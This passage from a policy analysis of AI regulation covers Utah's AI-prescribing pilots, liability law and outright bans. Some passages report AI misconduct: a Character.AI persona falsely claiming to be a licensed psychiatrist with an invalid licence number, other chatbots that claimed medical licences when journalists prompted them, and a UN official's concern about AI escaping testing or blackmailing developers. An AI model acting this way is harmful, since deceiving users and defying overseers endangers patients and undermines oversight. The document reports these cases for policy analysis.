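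The result also shows the risk of relying on evidence from other tasks. Doctronic's proposal had cited a study co-written by the company's founders. In its 500 urgent-care cases, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. The agreement rate was about eight percentage points lower in the pilot, which covered chronic renewals rather than urgent care.

Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Their employer wants to move on to the next stage. They disagreed with nearly one recommendation in ten, which suggests that they were not simply approving everything but cannot show what they missed. A few hundred cases are also too few to reveal a rare, serious error.

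A deeper problem with the design is that it compares the AI with physicians who reviewed its work, while supporters of the pilot say the right comparison is with the care people now get. The figures therefore don't show whether Doctronic's patients miss fewer tablets or end up in hospital less often than similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. The Office acknowledged in its status report that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later stages. It had only anecdotes, for example about the value of a service that works at night and in several languages. On this timetable, the system could gain much of its independence before anyone knows whether it is better than the care it is supposed to replace.

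An outside security test found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that firm blocks prevented the release of controlled drugs.

Stanford Law School reported in March that no independent evaluation was planned, but the Office has since started one. In late October 2026, the Office's FAQ contained no findings from that evaluation and no announcement that any group of drugs had reached the second stage. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but in August Fierce Healthcare still put the pilot in its first phase. The agreement's initial year ended in October, and the FAQ describes any continuation as a separate decision for the Office. The pilot evidently progressed more slowly in that year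 than both the company and its critics had expected.

### The licensing board's demand

On 20 April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members objected to the premise that renewals are routine. They wrote that a refill is when a clinician reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

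The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the Division and the Office replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and added in a footnote that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

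The reply addresses the immediate danger better than the board's main objection. If physicians approve every renewal, patients face little more risk than before, and a suspension would mostly have stopped the collection of evidence. But the board objected to renewals without a clinician's reassessment, which the agreement is meant to allow eventually. The state could offer only the results of earlier stages to support that step.

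The board had a stronger complaint about consultation. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking only for himself, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues first heard of the launch from the news. The AP also reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the refill scheme. The licensing board failed to stop the pilot, but the state has since changed its procedure. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals before approval, and outside evaluators approved by the Office will vet new ones.

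### Widening scope

TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, worried in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary that the scope of AI prescribing could widen over time, and found the contract unclear on Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. In May the Office found that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice, and proposed deleting the clause.

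The contract bars Doctronic from using the waiver to offer anything beyond renewals of the listed drugs. But the Office's director can amend the company's proposal in writing after consulting the Division, without a legislative vote or public consultation, so the limits depend on the officials who administer them. The amendments described in the FAQ have all made Doctronic's terms stricter.

The sandbox as a whole has moved the other way. A second company, Legion Health, is allowed to use AI to renew some psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce lists "hard stops" that force the system to hand the patient to a clinician, including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania and pregnancy. Legion may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives.

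Legion must also meet targets for agreement with clinicians, which TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports as more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and 99 per cent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's signed agreement lists rates that the company must measure but sets no targets for them. Doctronic's 91 per cent agreement rate would fall well short of Legion's targets if the two companies calculate agreement in the same way. Setting a pass mark in advance is valuable because it keeps officials from seeing the results first and then deciding that they are good enough.

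Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises three more pilots that the state announced in October 2026. August AI will renew long-term medicines for stable adults. Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems, which physical therapists will review at first. Nolla Health will treat acne. The state's slides for the licensing board mention about 40 further proposals. They also list Mello, one of the best-known critics of the earlier pilot, as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

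### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's pilot goes further than the others because its AI can start a treatment. When Doctronic renews a prescription, a clinician has already examined the patient, diagnosed the illness and chosen the drug. Nolla's software does all three. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how a patient scans her face with the app and enters her medical history. The software then scores the acne from clear to severe, uses the score and her health details to choose a treatment, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

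To offset this freedom, the state lets Nolla prescribe only eight mild medicines, all applied to the skin. The company's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. According to the FAQ, the system must also block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These limits fit the Office's stated rule that it is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm is to undo. The diagnosis may be the weaker point, because if the rash is not acne, even a harmless cream can delay the right treatment.

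Nolla's stages are shorter than Doctronic's, and some of its conditions are stricter. HealthDay reports that the first stage covers 100 patients, with review before each prescription is issued. The second covers 400 patients, with weekly review after issue, and the third requires a monthly check of at least 10 per cent. According to the FAQ, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Before Nolla can apply to move on, physicians must have agreed with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time, and the AI must not have missed any hard stops.

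| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew listed drugs for chronic conditions | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and start treatment |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients as signed; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
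| Sampling after that | 5–10% a month | Continuing samples, and audits after incidents | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed benchmarks | Over 98%, then 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

The separate rule that forbids any missed hard stop is probably the best idea in the table. A high agreement rate can hide dangerous misses, and this rule addresses the errors that matter most, at least those someone anticipated.

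The agreement also requires Nolla to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report triggers a pause and a return to full physician review. Staged autonomy needs a rule like this because otherwise the stages would only reduce supervision, and a company could keep the independence it earned with one version of its software even if a later version were worse.

Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This addresses part of the complaint about Doctronic, whose own staff judged its results. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, remains opposed. He told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising medicine alone should meet standards as high as those for humans, and that he doubted they could.

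The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist usually costs $150 to $300. Patients who cannot afford the visit may well prefer a mostly reliable app to no care at all. But patients who could pay for a dermatologist may use the app too, and for them it should be compared with the care a dermatologist would provide.

### Federal law

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law also restricts prescribing to licensed professionals, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts told the Associated Press that the AI falls under the FDA's authority, and the executives would not say whether they had asked for the agency's permission.

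The FDA has so far stayed out of the dispute. In January 2026 it declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview, according to a Politico report relayed by Becker's Hospital Review. By July its position had shifted a little. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, citing the Associated Press, reported that the agency said it had authorised no AI chatbot but intended to take a restrained approach. That restraint is an enforcement choice the agency could reverse. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) advises telehealth companies that device rules and federal limits on prescribing may apply to their tools whatever a state allows.

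The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in January of that year, would remove part of the uncertainty by allowing an AI system to count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law. The state concerned would have to authorise the system by statute, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise it as a device.

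The bill is stricter than Utah's sandbox in one respect, because it would have a federal regulator examine the product before patients use it. Doctronic might not currently qualify. Utah has promised not to enforce certain rules against the company, which may not amount to authorising its software to prescribe, and the FDA had authorised no chatbot by July. The bill sets no stages or required rate of agreement with physicians, and leaves the standard of proof to the FDA and the states. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

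## The case for free use with liability for harm

In Utah, officials approve each AI prescriber in advance and decide when it may work with less supervision. People with a more permissive view think most AI systems need neither step. They would let a firm use a system without asking anyone, and make the firm pay if the system does damage. The careful version of this view covers only harm that is small, reversible and possible to make up for with money, such as a misleading discount offer but not a fatal prescription.

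Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made a well-known general version of this case in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that the law should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear. The economist Steven Shavell was more guarded in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought liability had an advantage over regulation where firms understand their own risks better than regulators do, but lost it where firms cannot pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued.

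### What review costs and what it saves

Suppose one in every 1,000 conversations with an airline's chatbot produces a wrong answer that costs the customer $650, and a human reviewer would catch 80 per cent of these errors. Review would then prevent 52 cents of harm per conversation. If it cost $2 per conversation, that would be $1.48 more than the harm it prevents, and customers would bear that loss through higher fares or slower replies. If each wrong answer cost $10,000 instead, review would prevent $8 of harm for the same $2 and would be well worth having.

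To require review in the right places, a regulator would need these figures for every use of AI. The airline has the figures for its own chatbot or can get them. If it must pay for all the harm, it saves $8 by spending $2, so it has a reason to introduce review without being ordered to. It may also find a cheaper safeguard, such as making the chatbot quote the fare rules word for word.

Supporters add that regulators cannot foresee good uses. Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious, because people blame them for harmful products they approved but rarely complain about useful ones that never reached the market.

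This depends on the firm expecting to pay for the harm it causes. If only one injured customer in ten is compensated, reviewing a conversation saves the airline 80 cents instead of $8, so the airline will skip the review even though it prevents harm worth four times its cost.

### How the law already treats marketing

Marketing comes close to this model. A firm can advertise shoes without a licence or prior official approval. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase, even if the firm didn't intend to. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling. In Britain, the industry-funded Advertising Standards Authority applies a code of practice and can tell a firm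 to withdraw an advert, but cannot fine it.

These rules apply to adverts written by people and by software, so a firm that lets a system produce 10,000 versions of an advert is responsible for every one. The freedom to publish has exceptions. For example, EU law bans advertising prescription medicines to the public, and the AI Act will add duties for targeted job adverts.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

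In the best-known case on chatbots, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares after Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

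In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another.

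The decision does not require firms to pay for every chatbot error. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a firm that could prove careful testing might win. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never produced, which leaves open whether suitable terms would have protected it. Business Law Today also points out that the tribunal is not a court.

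Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, 15 months after booking the flights. This took months of e-mails and a small-claims case without a lawyer. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which many customers would not have done. For someone who values their time at C$30 an hour, 22 hours of work would have been worth more than the damages.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

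Under product liability law, an injured person usually has to show that a product was defective, but not that the company was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and states that software is a product. It covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026 (9 December before a May 2026 correction). Older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). This could matter a good deal for AI systems because companies update them often.

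If an AI symptom checker tells a woman with a blood clot that she has a pulled muscle, and she is badly injured as a result, she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that whichever is at issue is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

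No contract term can exclude this liability, so a disclaimer like the one Utah officials found in Doctronic's terms of service would not defeat her claim. But the company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers may well use this defence when a model fails in a way that surprises them.

The Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It would not cover Moffatt's overpaid fare, a wrongly stopped benefit, or a job advert that someone never saw. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers and importers, so a claim against a hospital that only uses a faulty system usually depends on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims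 easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Two uses of existing law in health

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users create and talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her 2024 lawsuit, which also named Google, alleged that Character.AI neither told his parent nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle five lawsuits, including Garcia's, from families in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. The families alleged that the chatbots had no verified age checks and no procedure for bringing in a clinician, and that their design encouraged emotional dependence, according to Holland & Knight.

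Character.AI has introduced new limits for minors since the first lawsuits. Supporters of liability would expect lawsuits to have this effect, although state investigations were also putting pressure on the company. Other chatbot firms learned that such claims can be expensive, but the settlements came before any court decided whether Character.AI was liable, so the cases did not establish what the law requires of these firms.

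Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI without waiting for an injury. It wants a court to stop the company from practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how an investigator opened a free account and chose "Emilie", a character presented as a doctor of psychiatry. He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression, asked whether he wanted to book an assessment, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

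Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that the company did not discuss the lawsuit but said that its users' characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. A disclaimer may not help much if the chatbot then assures a worried user that its licence is real. A New York bill would stop chatbot operators from using disclaimers to avoid liability. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* reports that New York's Senate passed the bill in May, after removing a right for individuals to sue.

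The Pennsylvania case shows that old laws can apply to new products, but it gives little support to free use. The state's Medical Practice Act requires prior permission, in the form of a licence, to practise medicine, and officials can enforce it without showing that anyone was injured. The lawsuit also did not quickly deter others. *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reported on 10 June that chatbots on five websites had claimed Pennsylvania medical licences when journalists prompted them, though less than six weeks is a short time for one case to change an industry.

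### When firms do not pay

Some losses are too small to sue over. If a misleading subscription offer costs 200,000 people $15 each, the firm gains $3 million and no single customer has a reason to hire a lawyer.

Other harm is hard to trace to its cause. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim that ChatGPT's advice led a man to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Even with a full transcript, a court would have to decide whether he would have gone to hospital sooner without the chatbot.

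The problem is worse when the harm appears only in statistics. Suppose a health app raises the number of heart attacks among its users from 10 to 11 in every 10,000. The app has caused one of the 11, but the chance that it caused any particular patient's heart attack is only about 9 per cent. If each patient must prove that the app was more likely than not the cause, all 11 lose their cases and the firm pays nothing.

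People who never learn of the harm cannot claim. For example, a woman who would have applied for a job does not know that an advertising system showed the advert mainly to men. The Directive's three-year limit for suing helps people who find out late, because it runs from the time they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable.

A firm may also have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing and staff. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company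 proposes to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer would not inherit the lawsuits, and people with unpaid claims would compete with other creditors for the proceeds. On 3 December, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported that two sales worth $44.7 million were awaiting court approval and that state attorneys general wanted more time.

Much of the company's value may have left with its staff. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* states that Disney hired 66 of the 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the $20 million it offered for a licence to the technology. That money goes to the employees, not to people with claims against their former employer. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) objects that the assets for sale include users'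 private conversations. The company could therefore pay its debts partly by selling the records of people it may have harmed. The families who settled in January had also sued Google, which could afford to pay, but victims of a small firm without a rich partner may have nobody else to sue.

Finally, compensation cannot undo a child's death. The threat of damages may still make a firm more careful, but only if the firm expects to survive long enough to pay them.

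### Ways to repair liability

Class actions make small losses worth pursuing by combining them in one case. The Directive also allows someone to claim on behalf of several injured people. But the claims must have enough in common, which is harder to show when a chatbot words each answer differently. Many American consumer contracts also require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator. Class actions do little for people who do not know they were harmed, and they cannot recover money from a company that has none.

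Governments could instead require AI firms to carry insurance, as they do for drivers. Insurance pays victims even if the firm fails, and an insurer can charge a careless firm more or insist on safeguards. However, insurers have little experience of how often these systems cause harm, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. A firm that cannot get insurance for a product cannot sell it, so compulsory insurance again makes firms get permission before selling, from an insurer rather than a regulator. Insurance also still pays only victims who can prove a claim. The Directive lets EU countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms but does not oblige them to.

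Regulators can punish a firm without waiting for a victim to sue, which helps when losses are small or harm is hidden. But they have to find the breach first, and a fine does not by itself compensate anyone. The fine also has to be large enough to deter firms. The New York bill allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, which is less than Character.AI was losing each month. An order to destroy a model can be a stronger deterrent because it takes away what the firm gained. Jones cites the FTC's 2022 order that WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy any models they had built with personal information from children under 13.

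If there were a duty to keep logs, claimants would not have to rely on having saved a screenshot. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but someone may discover an injury long after that, and the Directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence the company still has. Logs also cannot show what a patient would have done without the AI's advice, and they do not help someone who has no reason to ask for them.

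### Where the test leads in each setting

AI can do most marketing without human supervision, provided someone is liable for harm. The seller is usually easy to identify, a refund repairs most losses, and requiring a person to approve each advert or chatbot reply would often cost more than it saved. Liability works badly for adverts that exclude people from jobs or housing without their knowledge, and for selling that exploits an addiction. Regulators would have to test for these harms themselves, because complaints will not reveal most of them.

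In healthcare, patients usually know which company or clinic treated them and can sue it, even under Utah's agreements. The Directive also covers physical injury. But many medical errors are neither small nor reversible, so by its own standard the view does not justify unsupervised prescribing in general. It would justify letting an AI system book appointments, and perhaps Nolla's mild acne creams if the system can reliably tell acne from something worse. For riskier uses, liability can support advance checks but cannot replace them.

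In human-rights settings, public authorities can nearly always pay compensation, but the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials who chose the system may lose nothing. A benefits office that wrongly refuses claims saves money until people appeal, and many never do. Someone detained because of a mistaken prediction can rarely prove the mistake, so a claim for damages would usually fail. If a human-rights organisation's automated translation revealed a witness's identity, the witness could be killed long before any claim reached a court. Free use therefore suits only minor tasks, such as a chatbot that gives an office's opening hours.

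## The case for banning some uses outright

Supporters of bans argue that some uses of AI should not be allowed at all, even if a human approves every decision and anyone harmed can claim damages. For example, if a government scores citizens by their loyalty and cuts the benefits of those with low scores, a caseworker who checks every score carefully can correct errors, but the government is still punishing people for disloyalty.

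Supporters of a ban also object that supervision can make a bad system look respectable. Once an official signs the result, the claimant has to challenge an official's judgement instead of a computer's guess, and she may lose the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR. But the staff who work with a system may be the first to notice that it is failing. The objection is strongest where staff can reject individual results but have no say in whether the office uses the system.

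### Three grounds for a ban

People may want to ban a use because its aim is wrongful, its method cannot work, or nobody can undo the harm. These reasons are easy to confuse, but one way to separate them is to ask whether the objection would remain if the system never made a mistake.

Under the legal test in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), a state may interfere with privacy only for a legitimate purpose and by necessary and proportionate means. A loyalty score used to punish disloyalty fails this test because its purpose is not legitimate, and neither better data nor a better reviewer would change that purpose.

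One ground for banning a use is that the method does not work, as with emotion recognition systems that claim to infer from a face whether someone is lying or dangerous. According to OHCHR, this lacks a solid scientific basis, because researchers have found only a weak link between emotions and facial expressions, which also vary between cultures. A border officer who is told that a traveller's face "shows deceit" cannot check the claim. She may detain someone for no good reason if she follows it, and the system is useless if she ignores it. A ban on this ground should be reconsidered if new evidence shows that such a system works. Some people would still oppose a perfect lie detector as an invasion of the mind, but they would be objecting to its aim rather than its accuracy.

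Irreversible harm is a weaker ground for a ban by itself. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends detention for 200 people a year, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors. Fifty people are still wrongly detained and can't get that time back. But if judges working without the tool would wrongly detain 80, then under a ban 30 more people would be wrongly detained each year. Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody can make this comparison, because such wrongful detentions are rarely discovered. That is a good reason to distrust the tool, but it is also a reason to distrust the judges' own predictions.

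### From a moratorium to "red lines"

In September 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for bans on AI applications that cannot comply with human-rights law, as UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) reported. Her office cited social scoring by governments and systems that sort people into groups on prohibited discriminatory grounds as examples.

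Bachelet wanted a moratorium on other high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist. The authorities would have to show that remote biometric recognition met privacy standards and had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects before they could use it in public spaces. A moratorium therefore puts the burden of proof on the police, whereas ordinary litigation usually puts it on the person they stopped. The same report also recommends mandatory human supervision and decision-making where harm to rights is likely.

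Her successor, Volker Türk, has kept and widened this position. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, his office asked states in a June 2026 report to refrain from using AI, or to prohibit it, in high-risk contexts where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks. The report's examples are policing, border management, welfare administration and military uses. García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, thinks this effectively makes states prove that a system is safe, but notes that the report includes no binding way to enforce the duty. A government that wants to use a system would often decide for itself whether it had mitigated the risks.

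In September, Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, also called for "agreed red lines" between the countries that host AI companies and those in their supply chains. In that speech, he was mainly worried about AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025, had asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. They had not done so when Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, covered the speech. "Red lines" can mean a ban on scoring benefit claimants or a limit on how powerful a model may become, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

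Campaign groups have had more success in the EU. The chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says organisations such as EDRi and Access Now played an important role in protecting fundamental rights during the drafting of the AI Act. The final Act contained more bans than the European Commission had proposed. Both groups belong to #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition that wants further bans in migration, such as on automated risk profiles of people who cross borders.

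### Article 5 of the AI Act

Most of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2024 text, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, attaches conditions to each ban that determine how much it covers.

Two of the bans reach marketing. Suppose a betting company's software notices that a customer bets more after a loss, and sends him a bonus offer at exactly those moments, with a false warning that it expires in ten minutes. To apply the ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show that:

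- the technique is subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive;
- it materially distorts his behaviour by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision, or aims to do so;
- it causes him to take a decision he would not otherwise have taken; and
- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The false deadline probably meets the first condition, but clever timing alone might not. Losing the rent money would be significant harm, but losing €10 would not. The ban also covers significant harm to a group, so a regulator might be able to use it against an offer that cheats 200,000 people out of a small sum each.

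The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies even when a system uses no manipulative technique. It covers any system that exploits someone's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A gambler deep in debt might be protected because of his finances. The ban does not list addiction or grief, so a regulator would have to fit them under one of these grounds. Under the Act's recitals, common and lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves, so most adverts remain legal without human review.

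The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as public authorities. It applies to systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if the score leads to people being treated badly in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to what they did. A welfare office that picked people for fraud checks because they returned library books late would probably violate the ban on both grounds. A credit agency that uses past missed loan payments to predict future ones stays within one context, so the ban would apply only if the consequences were unjustified or disproportionate.

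The police may not use AI that relies solely on a profile or personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. An officer's approval does not make such a prediction lawful, because "solely" refers to the basis for the prediction, not to whether a person took part. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban concerns predictions about people, so it generally does not cover software that predicts which streets will have burglaries, even if officers keep stopping the same residents as a result.

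Real-time biometric identification comes closest to what Bachelet wanted to suspend. Article 5 forbids the police to use it in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine terrorist threat;
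- to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The rule is closer to a licensing system than to a ban because the police have so many ways to obtain permission. National law must allow the use, and the police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the data if it is refused.

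The exceptions make sense if the main concern is mistakes, but much less if it is surveillance. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 travellers a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000. Officers can question the five people flagged and let them go, but they cannot undo the scanning of all 50,000. OHCHR warns that such systems stop people from going about their lives unobserved and discourage them from assembling or speaking freely, and a more accurate camera would not change that.

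Article 5 is also inconsistent about methods that do not work. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but not in police interviews or at borders. If facial expressions are poor evidence that an employee is bored, they are also poor evidence that a suspect is lying, and the suspect has more to lose.

### State limits on AI therapy

Some American states have restricted AI therapy. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

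The law also bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. Even a therapist who read every message before her chatbot sent it would apparently break the rule on communication. But AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may also use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes sessions.

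Nevada's law, which took effect a month earlier, forbids AI companies to claim that their systems can provide professional mental-health care. It also bars professionals from using AI to treat patients directly, but lets them use it for administrative work. Utah's 2025 law instead allows mental-health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI, and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. A chatbot that is legal in Utah might therefore be illegal in Illinois.

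The strongest reason for the Illinois approach is that a bad answer can be fatal to a suicidal person, who may be alone when it arrives. This argument rests on preventing irreversible harm, so it depends on what happens to people who cannot see a therapist.

### The use of force without a person

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, are the extreme case, because no appeal can reverse a death. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a legal adviser to the Red Cross says such weapons may fail to distinguish a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. Better sensors might solve that problem, but they would not answer the moral objection that no machine should decide whether a person dies. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Türk wants to prohibit autonomous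 weapons that target people, and any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. On 29 October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. A conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November was left to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, but it works by consensus, so a few opponents can block that decision. Washington proposed a five-year process towards non-binding rules, while campaigners and the Red Cross wanted a one-year timetable. As the conference opened, observers quoted in The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* thought an agreement to start binding talks unlikely. Countries did agree by consensus to ban blinding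 lasers in 1995, but supporters of a landmine ban had to negotiate their treaty outside the UN process.

### What a ban gives up

Critics object that a ban stops the good a system could do. Face recognition, for example, might find an abducted child. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues, people who used the therapy chatbot Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list, although researchers monitored the conversations. The Illinois legislature would have to change the law before a company could offer such a chatbot as therapy without a licensed professional, however well it performed.

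The strength of the reply depends on the reason for the ban. If a system's aim is wrong, such as punishing disloyalty, achieving it more efficiently is no benefit. If the method cannot work, a ban gives up little. But if a system works reasonably well and its errors are irreversible, a ban may lead to some deaths as well as prevent others, and its supporters have to compare the two.

A moratorium with stated conditions suits such cases better than a permanent ban because it can be lifted once specified evidence is available. Someone must be able to gather that evidence, so a state could allow supervised trials of AI therapy while keeping the ban on unsupervised products, much as Utah makes its AI prescribers begin with a physician's review. People who think therapy requires a human relationship would still object, but their objection would be about the aim of therapy rather than its safety.

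### Gaps in the definitions

The other objection is that companies and authorities can get around a ban. The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a developer might call its product a "wellness companion" and leave the conversations unchanged. It is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot "offers" therapy when a user describes his depression. A definition wide enough to include such chatbots would make them refuse ordinary emotional conversations, but a narrow one would miss the products people use. The AI Act has a larger gap, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

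Supporters reply that every law has borderline cases and that lawmakers can define a use by what the system does, whatever its maker calls it. Other laws, including the GDPR and consumer law, still apply to a system that falls outside Article 5. The Commission must also consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing.

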